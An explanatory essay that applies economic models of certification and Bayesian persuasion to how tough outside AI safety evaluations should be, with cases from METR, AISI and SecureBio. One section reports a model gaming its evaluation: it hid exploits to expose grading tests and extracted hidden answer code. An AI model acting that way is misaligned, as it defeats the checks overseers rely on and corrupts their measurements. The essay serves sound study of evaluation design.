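# How stringent a safety evaluation should be when an AI developer seeks outside endorsement

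## What a developer chooses when it chooses an evaluation

A safety evaluation tests whether people can rely on an AI system without serious harm. Some evaluations measure what the system can do, such as breaking into a computer network or helping to design a pathogen. Others look for bad behaviour such as deception, or try to get past the system's safeguards. The usual method, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, is to give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. The developer, the company that builds the system, runs many of these tests itself, but it has an obvious interest in the results. So it also lets outside bodies, the evaluators, test the system and report what they find. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists validating safety claims and building trust among the reasons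 for doing so.

The people a developer hopes to persuade face different decisions. A regulator decides whether to let the system onto the market. The European Union's AI Act requires a third-party assessment before some high-risk systems can enter the market, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. Companies decide whether to buy the system, and investors decide whether to invest. An insurer decides whether to write a policy and at what price. AIUC, a start-up that insures AI agents, told Fortune (2025) that systems that pass its audit could get better terms. However, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that current evaluation methods are unfit for underwriting, as Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* reports. Members of the public decide whether to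 use the product. Here, "observers" means all of these people, and an "endorsement" is their decision to approve, buy, insure or otherwise rely on the system.

NPR reported in autumn 2026 that no law yet requires outside evaluation of general-purpose models, and developers largely decide who tests them, when, for how long and with what access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes in gentler terms how developers engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". A developer may ask an assessor to check work the developer has already done, to test the model by independent methods, or to lend expertise.

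When OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make the model by training it further. OpenAI asked outsiders to review its experiments rather than run new ones, because few outside bodies have the infrastructure to do so. That is a reasonable justification, and OpenAI changed its procedure in response to the reviewers' comments. Still, a reviewer of someone else's experiment will miss errors that a second experiment would expose.

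### Toughness and accuracy

People call an evaluation hard when it is tough or when it is accurate. Toughness is how readily the evaluator fails a system when the evidence is mixed or uninformative. Two evaluators who read the same transcripts but set different passing thresholds differ in toughness. Accuracy is how well the evidence separates safe systems from unsafe ones. Reading ten times as many transcripts makes an evaluator more accurate, whatever the threshold.

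The economists Gill and Sgroi (2011), in *The Optimal Choice of Pre-Launch Reviewer*, define measures of a reviewer's accuracy and toughness. They wrote about reviewers of new products, but the measures also apply to AI safety evaluations. Accuracy, which they call expertise, is the share of good products that pass minus the share of bad products that pass. Toughness is the share of good products that fail. If toughness rises while accuracy stays fixed, the evaluator fails more good products and gives fewer false passes, which are passes given to bad products.

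How tough an AI evaluation is depends first on its pass mark, which often comes from the developer's own safety policy. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has a "Critical" level for cyber capability. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Each qualification in that definition makes it easier for a model to stay below the level. An evaluator who set the threshold at a single well-defended system, with a human assisting, would fail more models on the same evidence.

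How a developer treats ambiguous results matters as much. In August 2026, preliminary tests of OpenAI's forthcoming model Astra gave strong but not decisive results. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it tightened its security controls and paused internal work that did not meet them. It did not place Astra at that level until 1 September, when it had more evidence. During those weeks OpenAI followed the tough rule, counting uncertain evidence against the model. Under the easy rule, it would have waited for proof of danger before acting.

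### What a pass means

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities mostly look for something harmful, and the system passes if they do not find it. A weak search therefore makes passing easier, and so do difficult tasks. If the evaluator sets hacking exercises that only the best human experts could solve, a model that could do real damage with simpler methods will fail the exercises and look safe. The Frontier Model Forum wants reviewers to catch tests that are too difficult to reveal harm a model could do, as well as tests that are too easy to give warning.

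Researchers have measured effort better than any other part of the search. Language models work in tokens, which are fragments of words, and evaluators usually cap how many tokens a model may use on a task. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised the cap on its cyber tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the estimated length of task that the leading models complete 80 per cent of the time, measured in a skilled human's working time, rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. In one simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model could finish with fewer than 30 million tokens.

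Differences of that size can change whether a model passes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, on work with the security firm Irregular, gives the illustration of a model that succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts at 2 million tokens and 30 per cent at 50 million. Runs at the higher cap cost AISI about $10 each on average, so the expense comes from the many tasks and repetitions that a reliable estimate needs. Extra tokens do not help equally on all tasks. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model levelled off within its usual token budget, and AISI suspects that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work.

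Even a clear failure may be weak evidence about the capability being tested. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview could not complete AISI's simulated attack on industrial control systems. AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at such attacks, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of the exercise.

The access a developer grants determines which version of a model the evaluator tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risk, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to design genetic sequences that evade the screening tools of DNA suppliers. The version with safeguards refused. A "railfree" version, without the trained refusals, scored higher than any other model SecureBio had tested, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, though the method it found would be inconvenient for a criminal to use. Each result can support a true claim,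 the refusal about the product customers use and the score about what the model could do for someone who defeats the safeguards. The refusal does not show that the model is unable to do the task.

Evaluators can learn even more if the developer lets them inspect a model's internal workings or train it further. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, expect such access to reduce false negatives, by which they mean dangerous capabilities that go undetected. They also identify drawbacks, chiefly the risk that trade secrets leak. A few evaluators now work inside developers, where they can see source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

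Time and scope also limit what an evaluation can find. Charnock and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, yet outside evaluators had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for about a week. NPR reported that SecureBio agreed to five business days to evaluate Astra and narrowed its assessment to fit, but then received four. With more time, evaluators can build tests suited to the model and rerun doubtful ones, which also guards against false alarms. On scope, Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 Anthropic paper arguing that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

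Limiting an evaluation's effort, access, time or scope makes it both less accurate and easier to pass, because the verdict is a pass unless the evaluator finds something. These limits would affect only accuracy if the evaluator passed or failed doubtful cases evenhandedly. The developer's evaluation then gives what *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) calls a "lower bound" on capability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) goes further and holds that current tests cannot in general rule out a given harmful capability.

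### One model, three time horizons

How an evaluator scores ambiguous runs can affect the result more than all of these settings. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures how much work AI models can do unaided, published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives a model software tasks (more than 100, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*) and estimates its 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

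GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software set-up. It hid exploits in its interim submissions on one task to expose the tests that would grade it, and on another it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the attempts leaves several of the most informative long tasks without data and raises the estimate to 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. Counting them as successes raises it to more than 270 hours, far outside the range that the tasks can reliably measure. METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement.

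The lowest estimate of a model's time horizon best supports a safety claim, since a model that manages only short tasks is less able to automate AI research or operate beyond human control. METR had earlier judged another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a low-risk improvement on its predecessors with a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. Giving no credit for cheating lowers the measured horizon, so this strict scoring rule makes the safety evaluation more lenient and the developer's claim easier to support.

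There is a decent argument for the rule, because a model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the task. But breaking into the marking system is also a skill, and arguably one that a safety evaluator should count. The time-horizon test changed METR's view very little. METR relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-run trend in AI capabilities, which led it to believe that the model was not significantly more capable than its rivals and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement.

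### How far a result should move an observer

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the size of the move. An observer begins with a prior, the probability that the system is safe before the result is known, and ends with a posterior, the probability afterwards. For a pass the rule is:

posterior = (prior × P(pass | safe)) ÷ (prior × P(pass | safe) + (1 − prior) × P(pass | unsafe))

Here P(pass | safe) is the chance that a safe system passes, and P(pass | unsafe) is the chance that an unsafe one does. After a fail, the formula uses the chances of failing instead. The observer endorses the system if the posterior reaches the observer's approval threshold. That threshold is presumably higher for a regulator who would be held responsible for a disaster than for a customer who wants documents summarised.

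Suppose an observer thinks a system is as likely to be safe as unsafe, a prior of 0.5. The evaluator draws two pieces of evidence, each of which is correct with probability 0.7. The evaluator passes the system if both pieces indicate that it is safe and fails it if both indicate that it is unsafe. If they disagree, the evaluator passes the system with probability φ, so a low φ means a tough evaluation. This set-up comes from Gill and Sgroi's (2005) model of certification in *Sequential Decisions with Tests*.

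A safe system produces two good pieces of evidence with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, two bad ones with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and mixed evidence with probability 0.42. For an unsafe system, the first two probabilities are swapped. If the toughest evaluator, who fails all mixed evidence, assesses 100 safe systems and 100 unsafe ones, on average 49 safe systems and 9 unsafe ones pass. The posterior probability that a system is safe is therefore 49/58, or 0.845, if it passes and 51/142, or 0.359, if it fails.

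| Evaluation | Safe systems that pass | Unsafe systems that pass | Probability of safety after a pass | Probability of safety after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toughest (φ = 0) | 49% | 9% | 0.845 | 0.359 |
| Neutral (φ = 0.5) | 70% | 30% | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Easiest (φ = 1) | 91% | 51% | 0.641 | 0.155 |

*Own calculation: prior 0.5, each piece of evidence right with probability 0.7.*

Passing the toughest evaluation is a stronger sign that a system is safe than passing the easiest, because it takes two good pieces of evidence. Failing the toughest is a weaker sign that a system is unsafe, because roughly half of all safe systems fail it, many of them on mixed evidence, whereas a system fails the easiest only when both pieces are bad. For the developer of a safe system, choosing the toughest evaluation over the easiest makes a pass more convincing but lowers the chance of getting one from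 91 per cent to 49.

In every row the gap between the pass rates of safe and unsafe systems is 40 percentage points, so the three evaluations are equally accurate by Gill and Sgroi's measure. A tougher evaluation raises the posteriors after both a pass and a fail, whereas a more accurate one moves them further apart. If each piece of evidence were right with probability 0.9, the neutral evaluation would yield a posterior of 0.90 after a pass and 0.10 after a fail (own calculation), instead of 0.70 and 0.30.

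The same arithmetic applies to the search for a dangerous capability. Absence of evidence counts for something if the evaluator looked hard, though the Frontier Model Forum rightly lists "treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence" among common flaws in safety reasoning. If a search never raises a false alarm and finds the capability in nine out of ten unsafe systems, finding nothing raises the probability of safety from a prior of 0.5 to 0.91. If the search finds the capability in only three out of ten, the probability rises to 0.59 (own calculation).

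The example assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent and that the observer knows how tough the evaluation was. Both assumptions are doubtful when the system is an AI model. Two benchmarks that share a token cap or a software set-up may miss the same thing, and what the observer knows about the evaluation depends in practice on disclosure. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes a capability claim that omits the test conditions as "really just a claim about a testing configuration". SecureBio publishes the configurations and the access window it had, and says so when it thinks its access was insufficient. With other evaluations, observers may have to guess which row of the table applies.

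The guess matters most to an observer whose threshold lies between the values in the rows. With a threshold of 0.6, a pass in any of the three evaluations is enough. At 0.8, only a pass in the toughest is enough. An observer with a threshold of 0.35 would endorse even a system that failed the toughest evaluation, but not one that failed either of the others.

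## The case for the easiest evaluation that still convinces

If passing any of the three evaluations would persuade an observer to endorse, the developer does best to choose the easiest. The developer is more likely to fail a harder one. Passing the hardest would make the observer more confident, but the developer gains nothing from that because the observer would endorse either way.

The argument need not be cynical. When a tough evaluator turns away safe systems, the people who would have used them lose out too.

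Lerner and Tirole (2006) gave this view its standard form in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*. In their model, a "sponsor", such as an inventor or an issuer of securities, must persuade strangers that its product is good. The sponsor first picks a certifier from candidates that differ in how much they favour sponsors over quality for users. The certifier studies the product and decides whether to endorse it, and may ask for changes to its price or design. Users then decide whether to adopt it. In Gill and Sgroi's summary of the result, the sponsor prefers the certifier most biased in its favour among those whose endorsement would still lead users to adopt.

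### Why weaker products need stricter certifiers

Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, restate the model in a few symbols. A user who adopts the product gets a benefit of a + b + c. Here a is the product's strength as everyone sees it, b is quality that neither the sponsor nor the users can observe, and c is whatever the sponsor concedes to users, such as a lower price. Users adopt if they expect the total to be at least zero. The certifier learns b and endorses the product if

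a + b + c + α × (sponsor's profit) ≥ 0

where α is the weight the certifier gives to the sponsor's profit. A certifier with α = 0 endorses only what fully informed users would adopt. As α rises, the certifier lets through products with lower b, and users, who understand this, think less of its endorsement.

Suppose b is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1, and a sponsor that concedes nothing earns 1 if users adopt its product. A product with a = −0.2 needs an average b of 0.2 among endorsed products. A certifier achieves this by passing every product with b above −0.6, which is 80 per cent of them. A weaker product, with a = −0.4, needs a certifier who passes only products with b above −0.2, or 60 per cent. But if its sponsor concedes a price cut of 0.2, users find the product as attractive as the stronger one, and the certifier can pass 80 per cent. The sponsor then earns 0.8 with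 probability 0.8, or 0.64 on average, compared with 0.60 without the price cut (own calculation).

For an AI developer, a case Lerner and Tirole did not have in mind, a concession might be a lower price, a promise to pay for damage, or a release limited to vetted customers. A company whose earlier systems have caused no trouble could use a lenient evaluator, while an unknown company would need a strict one or generous concessions.

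Lerner and Tirole also largely defend the sponsor's freedom to choose. They find that regulation cannot improve on private choices for mildly attractive products, and that partial regulation reduces social welfare for attractive ones. But their model covers only sponsors, certifiers and users. An AI system that helps someone make a pathogen harms people who neither bought nor approved it, so I would not extend the welfare result to that case.

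### Evidence from standard-setting bodies

Standard-setting bodies set the technical specifications that let different companies' products work together. A company may gain a great deal if a standard includes its patented technology, and it often has several bodies to choose from. Chiao and colleagues collected the rules of 59 such bodies, mostly in electronics, telecommunications and information technology.

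One score rated each body's friendliness to sponsors from 0 to 4. A body earned one point each for being a special interest group, having only corporate members, deciding by majority vote, and being founded after 1995. A second score counted the concessions each body required of sponsors: licensing their patents on reasonable terms or free of charge, and accepting a formal process for settling disputes.

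Friendlier bodies demanded fewer concessions, as the model predicts. The correlation between the friendliness and concession scores was −0.53, and the relationship held when the researchers controlled for the type of technology. Bodies that required free licences averaged 0.6 on friendliness, compared with 1.6 for the others.

The prediction that better products go to friendlier bodies has much weaker support. Chiao and colleagues used the maturity of a technical field as a stand-in for the attractiveness of its standards. Bodies in mature fields averaged 1.7 on friendliness and the others 1.1, a difference just short of significance at the usual 5 per cent level (p = 0.06). The printed coefficient in their regression is negative, although they describe it as positive.

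The data also do not show how readily each body approved weak technologies, because the friendliness score is based on membership, voting rules and age. Only 9 per cent of the bodies had free-licensing rules and only 9 per cent had a process for disputes, so some comparisons depend on a handful of organisations. The sample also excludes bodies that closed before 2002. I think the study is decent evidence that sponsors trade concessions against friendliness, but little evidence that they choose the most lenient body that users will believe.

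The trade-off also depends on how many bodies there are to choose from. If there are only a few, a friendly one may have to demand large concessions, because users would otherwise disbelieve its endorsements of the weak technologies it attracts. When Chiao and colleagues split their sample by the number of rival bodies in each field, three of the four components of friendliness significantly predicted concessions in fields with many bodies, and none did in fields with few. Few outside bodies can evaluate the most advanced AI models, so AI developers are probably closer to the second case.

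### The highest achievable pass rate

Lerner and Tirole's sponsor chooses among certifiers, whereas *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) lets the interested party design the investigation itself. In the paper's example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the truth, and a judge wants to convict only the guilty. Both initially believe there is a 0.3 probability that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor decides which forensic tests to run and which witnesses to call, and must report the full outcome. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

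Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty. An investigation that always uncovered the truth would lead to 30 convictions. The prosecutor does better with one that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows how the investigation works and still convicts all 60, because half of them are guilty.

If the developer is the prosecutor and the observer is the judge, a safe system corresponds to a guilty defendant. The highest achievable pass rate is then the prior divided by the approval threshold. Write p for the prior, t for the threshold and R for the share of all systems that pass. A pass convinces the observer only if at least a share t of the passing systems are safe. Safe systems that pass therefore make up at least t × R of all systems, and they cannot make up more than p, the share that are safe to begin with. So

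t × R ≤ p, which means R ≤ p ÷ t.

To reach this limit, the developer needs an evaluation that every safe system passes. If a pass more than convinces the observer, the developer can raise the false-pass rate, the share of unsafe systems that pass, and still win the endorsement. It raises the rate until the posterior after a pass falls to exactly t, which happens when the rate is p(1 − t) ÷ ((1 − p)t).

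| Approval threshold | Highest pass rate | Unsafe systems that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 42.9% |
| 0.75 | 40% | 14.3% |
| 0.9 | 33.3% | 4.8% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |

*Own calculation from Kamenica and Gentzkow's model: prior 0.3, every safe system passes.*

If the observer's prior already meets the threshold for endorsement, the observer endorses without an evaluation, and the developer has no reason to submit to one.

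The observer gains nothing from an evaluation designed this way. A judge who acquitted everybody would be right 70 per cent of the time. After the prosecutor's investigation, the judge acquits 40 per cent of defendants, all of them innocent, and convicts 60 per cent, half of them guilty, so the judge is still right in 40 + 30 = 70 per cent of cases (own calculation). The result holds at every threshold, because the observer declines after a fail, as it would have done without the evaluation, and is indifferent between endorsing and declining after a pass.

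The evaluation may leave other people worse off. The observer with a threshold of 0.5, who would have endorsed none of 100 systems without the evaluation, now endorses 60, of which 30 are unsafe. The observer accepts that risk in return for the benefits of the 30 safe ones, but a customer may set a threshold without considering harm to anyone else.

### Which assumptions hold for AI developers

Kamenica and Gentzkow's developer can choose any evaluation, including a perfect one, but real evidence is less reliable. If the prior in the earlier example falls to 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5, the neutral evaluation only just convinces the observer. It passes 42 per cent of systems, well short of the 60 per cent that would pass if the developer could choose any evaluation. Passing even the toughest evaluation raises the posterior to only 0.7, so no choice of toughness will persuade an observer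 whose threshold is 0.9 (own calculation). To persuade that observer, the developer needs a more accurate evaluation.

Kamenica and Gentzkow answer that the unknown fact can be defined as the result of the most informative investigation available. "Safe" would then mean "would pass the best evaluation we have". The mathematics still holds under this definition, but a regulator who wants to be 90 per cent sure that a system is safe will not accept being 90 per cent sure that it would pass an evaluation with known gaps.

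The model also requires the developer to commit to a design in advance and report truthfully what the evaluation finds. Clinical trials come close to this, because major medical journals accept a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling any patients. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a weaker requirement leads to the same outcome. The developer may withhold results, as long as observers know which evaluation it chose and can verify whatever it does report. AI developers often don't meet this weaker requirement either, since observers may never hear of an evaluation that went badly. If observers can't tell whether results are missing, or doubt the evaluator's honesty, a pass that would otherwise have only just convinced them no longer does.

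Weaker commitment cannot raise the ceiling on endorsements, because Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication gives the interested party more. An observer who confuses one evaluation with another can raise it. For example, an observer with a threshold of 0.9 who mistakes the first evaluation in the table for the third will endorse 60 per cent of systems, and half of those will be unsafe.

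In both models, the developer doesn't know in advance whether its system is safe, but AI developers often have their own test results before outsiders begin. A safe system would pass both a perfect evaluation and the prosecutor's kind, so a developer who knows its system is safe loses nothing by choosing the perfect one. If the developer knows its system is unsafe, it does better with the prosecutor's kind, which the system would pass three times in seven, than with a perfect evaluation, which it would never pass. Observers therefore have some reason to treat the choice of an easy evaluation as a bad sign. This inference is weaker when evaluators make mistakes, because a safe system might then fail a tough evaluation, which gives its developer an honest reason to avoid one.

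The least plausible assumption for AI products is that observers have no private signals, because customers try the products and news of failures spreads. Suppose each observer has a private signal that is right with probability 0.6, and the threshold for endorsing is 0.5. If the developer designs the evaluation so that a pass yields a posterior of exactly 0.5, an observer with a bad signal falls to 0.4 and declines. Only half the observers endorse after a pass, so the developer wins 30 per cent of possible endorsements. If a pass yields 0.6 instead, the pass rate drops to 50 per cent, but even observers with bad signals endorse after a pass, so the developer wins 50 per cent of possible endorsements (own calculation). Gill and Sgroi, who include private signals in their model, find that the toughest evaluation available can be the developer's best choice.

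### When thresholds differ or are unknown

An evaluation that only just convinces leaves no room for a mistake about the threshold. If the developer designs for a threshold of 0.5 and the true one is 0.52, it gets no endorsements. Designing for 0.55 would lower the pass rate from 60 to 54.5 per cent, which seems worthwhile for the margin for error.

When observers' thresholds differ more widely, the developer has to choose which observers to convince. Suppose half have a threshold of 0.5, half have a threshold of 0.9, and all have a prior of 0.3. An evaluation designed for the lenient half has a pass rate of 60 per cent and convinces half the observers when the system passes, so it wins an average of 30 per cent of possible endorsements. One designed for the strict half has a pass rate of only 33 per cent but convinces everyone when the system passes, so it wins 33 per cent. The developer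 should aim at the lenient observers only if their share exceeds the lower threshold divided by the higher one, here 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or 56 per cent (own calculation). The same arithmetic applies to a single observer whose threshold the developer does not know, with probabilities in place of shares. If the developer needs a regulator's approval before it can sell to anyone, it should design for the regulator's threshold, however lenient the customers are.

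The easiest convincing evaluation may have no advantage when observers have many different thresholds. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of observers who endorse after any result equals the posterior. Posteriors average out to the prior, so every evaluation wins 30 per cent of possible endorsements on average, the same as with no evaluation (own calculation). If thresholds cluster towards the top, each gain in confidence wins over more observers than the last. The developer's payoff curve is then convex, and Kamenica and Gentzkow show that full disclosure is best for the developer. If thresholds cluster towards the bottom, the curve is concave and the developer does best to reveal nothing.

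These calculations assume that the developer shares the observers' prior, but a developer is usually more confident in its own system than outsiders are. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, extend the analysis to cases where the priors differ. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, prove roughly that each side expects a more informative test to bring the other's belief closer, on average, to its own prior. Suppose the developer thinks its system is safe with probability 0.9, while observers put the probability at 0.3. The developer expects a 94 per cent chance of passing the evaluation designed for a threshold of 0.5, and a 90 per cent chance of passing the one designed for 0.9 (own calculation). It therefore gives up very little by aiming at the strictest observer it hopes to persuade,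 whereas a developer who shared the observers' doubts would see its chance of passing fall from 60 per cent to 33.

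## The case for a tough evaluation

A developer needs a pass that is strong enough evidence of safety to win over a customer who has caught the system inventing a court case. Gill and Sgroi's two papers on toughness build on this point. In *Sequential Decisions with Tests*, observers decide one after another and can only endorse or decline. In *The Optimal Choice of Pre-Launch Reviewer*, they decide at the same time, and the developer sets its price after seeing the result. In both models, the developer knows whether its system is safe but cannot prove it, and a developer with an unsafe system chooses the same evaluation as one with a safe system.

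### A pass that outweighs a bad experience

In the sequential model, observers start with a 0.5 probability that the system is safe. They endorse it if their updated probability is above 0.5 and toss a coin if it is exactly 0.5. Each observer has a private signal, good or bad, that is as likely to be right as each of the evaluator's two pieces of evidence. Only the verdict becomes public, and everyone knows how tough the evaluation was.

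Suppose signals and evidence are right with probability 0.7, as in the earlier example. A pass in the neutral evaluation then carries as much weight as one good signal, so a pass and a bad signal cancel out, and an observer with a bad signal tosses a coin. If the evaluation is slightly tougher than neutral, a pass weighs slightly more than the bad signal, and the observer endorses. A fail in this tougher evaluation weighs slightly less than a good signal, so an observer with a good signal still endorses.

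| Evaluation | Probability of safety after a pass and a bad private signal | After a fail and a good private signal | Chance that a safe system wins the endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.70 |
| Easiest | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| Neutral | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Just tougher than neutral | just above 0.50 | just above 0.50 | about 0.91 |
| Toughest | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.85 |

*Own calculation from the sequential model: one observer, prior 0.5, signals and evidence right with probability 0.7.*

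With a single observer, a tough evaluation can only help a safe developer. If the system passes, the observer endorses it regardless of their private signal. If it fails, the observer follows that signal, as they would have without an evaluation. An easy evaluation can only hurt the developer, because the observer still follows the private signal after a pass but always declines to endorse after a fail.

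Gill and Sgroi prove that a safe developer prefers any tough evaluation to a neutral or easy one. Observers respond in the same way to every tough evaluation, so making one a little easier raises the chance of a pass without changing their response. The toughest evaluation is therefore the least attractive of the tough ones. Gill and Sgroi then show algebraically that the developer still prefers it to both the neutral evaluation and the easiest one.

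The same reasoning shows that the developer should choose an evaluation only just tougher than neutral. No choice is strictly the best, because the developer could always do slightly better by making a tough evaluation a little easier. But if it makes the evaluation neutral, the chance of endorsement drops from 0.91 to 0.70.

### Runs of copied endorsements

When several observers decide in turn, each can see what the earlier ones chose but not why. Without an evaluation, the first observer endorses after a good signal and declines after a bad one, so the second can infer the first one's signal. The second then makes the same choice if the two signals agree and tosses a coin if they differ.

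Suppose the first two observers both endorse. The third knows that the first had a good signal and that the second probably did too. Even if the third has a bad signal, the balance of evidence favours endorsing. The fourth therefore learns nothing from the third's choice and is in the same position, so everyone afterwards endorses. Economists call this an informational cascade.

A run of refusals can start in the same way, even against a safe system. If signals are right three times in four, Gill and Sgroi give a 20 per cent chance that a run in the wrong direction has begun by the tenth observer. A safe developer can lose the whole market because two early customers received wrong signals.

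A pass in a tough evaluation starts a run of endorsements at once. After a fail, the developer can still win endorsements, but it is harder, because a run of endorsements takes two good signals in a row while the first observer to decline starts a run of refusals. After a pass in an easy evaluation, a single endorsement is enough to start a run of endorsements, and a run of refusals takes two bad signals in a row. Easy evaluations therefore do better with many observers than with one.

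Gill and Sgroi let the number of observers vary at random. With ten observers expected, a safe system wins an average of 7.4 endorsements with no evaluation, 7.5 with the neutral one, 7.9 with the easiest, 8.0 with the toughest and 8.8 with one just tougher than neutral (own calculation, again assuming each signal is right with probability 0.7). The easiest evaluation now beats the neutral one. The toughest still beats the easiest, but only by 0.16 of an endorsement, and the formulas imply that this gap stays below a quarter of an endorsement however many observers there are (own calculation). For a developer with a large market, the model supports a mildly tough evaluation much more strongly than a very tough one.

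Gill and Sgroi report that the gain over the neutral evaluation peaks at 25 per cent for the toughest evaluation and 50 per cent for the barely tough one. Both peaks occur when the developer expects only one observer and signals are hardly better than a coin toss (own calculation). The evaluator's evidence is then nearly uninformative too, and a pass persuades the observer only because the observer knows so little. When signals are right with probability 0.7, the gains with one observer are 21 per cent for the toughest evaluation and 30 per cent for the barely tough one. With ten observers, they are 8 and 19 per cent.

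Similar runs could occur among AI customers, since companies announce which AI systems they have adopted and others take note. In the model, however, a run never ends, because observers see only one another's decisions and not how the product performed. In practice, a publicised accident would end it.

### How much depends on the prior

The sequential model's prior of 0.5 is also the threshold for endorsing, so observers start out undecided. Moving the prior a little in either direction changes which evaluation is best.

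| Prior | No evaluation | Easiest | Toughest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.85 |

*Chance that a safe system wins the endorsement. Own calculation: one observer, threshold 0.5, signals and evidence right with probability 0.7.*

At a prior of 0.4, a safe developer would rather have no evaluation. Failing even the toughest one lowers the belief of an observer with a good signal to 0.47, just under the threshold, so failing is no longer harmless. At 0.6, a pass in the easiest evaluation outweighs a bad signal, and the developer does better with an evaluation it will probably pass. At 0.1, only a pass in a tough evaluation can persuade observers, and only those with good signals.

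The accuracy of private signals matters as much. Suppose they are right with probability 0.6, the evaluator's evidence is still right with probability 0.7, and the prior is again 0.5. A pass in any evaluation then outweighs a bad signal, and a fail in any evaluation outweighs a good one. A safe system has a 0.91 chance of endorsement with the easiest evaluation and 0.49 with the toughest (own calculation), so Lerner and Tirole's advice to choose the most lenient evaluator that users will believe applies again. If private signals are right more than about 84 per cent of the time, no result changes the observer's mind and the choice of evaluation makes no difference.

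How much observers know about an AI system depends on what the developer claims about it. A company that has used a system for a month has good evidence about how often it makes mistakes in ordinary work, but almost none about whether it could help somebody make a pathogen. The sequential model therefore gives a better argument for a tough evaluation when the developer claims everyday reliability than when it claims that a dangerous capability is absent.

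The advantage of a tough evaluation also depends on observers seeing only a pass or a fail. If the evaluator in the first table published both pieces of evidence, a safe system would win the endorsement with probability 0.78, less than the 0.85 it gets from the toughest pass/fail evaluation (own calculation). Part of the benefit of toughness comes from concealing how badly a system failed. Two bad pieces of evidence would put off every observer, but a "fail" from a tough evaluation could also mean that the evidence was mixed.

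Developers may well prefer pass/fail verdicts. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) finds that simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate the market when sellers choose what information to provide. But some AI evaluators publish far more than a verdict. METR, for example, published three time horizons for one model. Readers of such a report can apply whatever pass mark they choose.

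### When the developer can change its price

The results for a single observer change abruptly because the observer must either endorse or decline. A developer that can adjust its terms can offer a discount after a fail instead of losing the sale, and can charge more after a pass.

In *The Optimal Choice of Pre-Launch Reviewer*, a safe product is worth 1 to a buyer and an unsafe one is worth nothing. A buyer who thinks the product is safe with probability 0.6 will therefore pay up to 0.6. If buyers have no private signals, the developer sets its price equal to the posterior and sells to everyone. For a safe developer,

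expected revenue = P(pass | safe) × price after a pass + P(fail | safe) × price after a fail.

Gill and Sgroi prove that this quantity is convex in toughness, so it is always highest at one of the two extremes. A developer should therefore choose either the toughest evaluation available or the softest.

For example, an evaluation might yield good, blank or bad evidence, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for a safe system and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 for an unsafe one. The evaluator always passes good evidence and fails bad evidence, so toughness depends only on how it treats blank evidence. The softest evaluator passes all blank cases, and so passes 80 per cent of safe systems and 40 per cent of unsafe ones, a safe-to-unsafe ratio of 2. A neutral evaluator passes half the blank cases, giving 70 and 30 per cent, a ratio of 2.33. The toughest passes none of them, giving 60 and 20 per cent, a ratio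 of 3.

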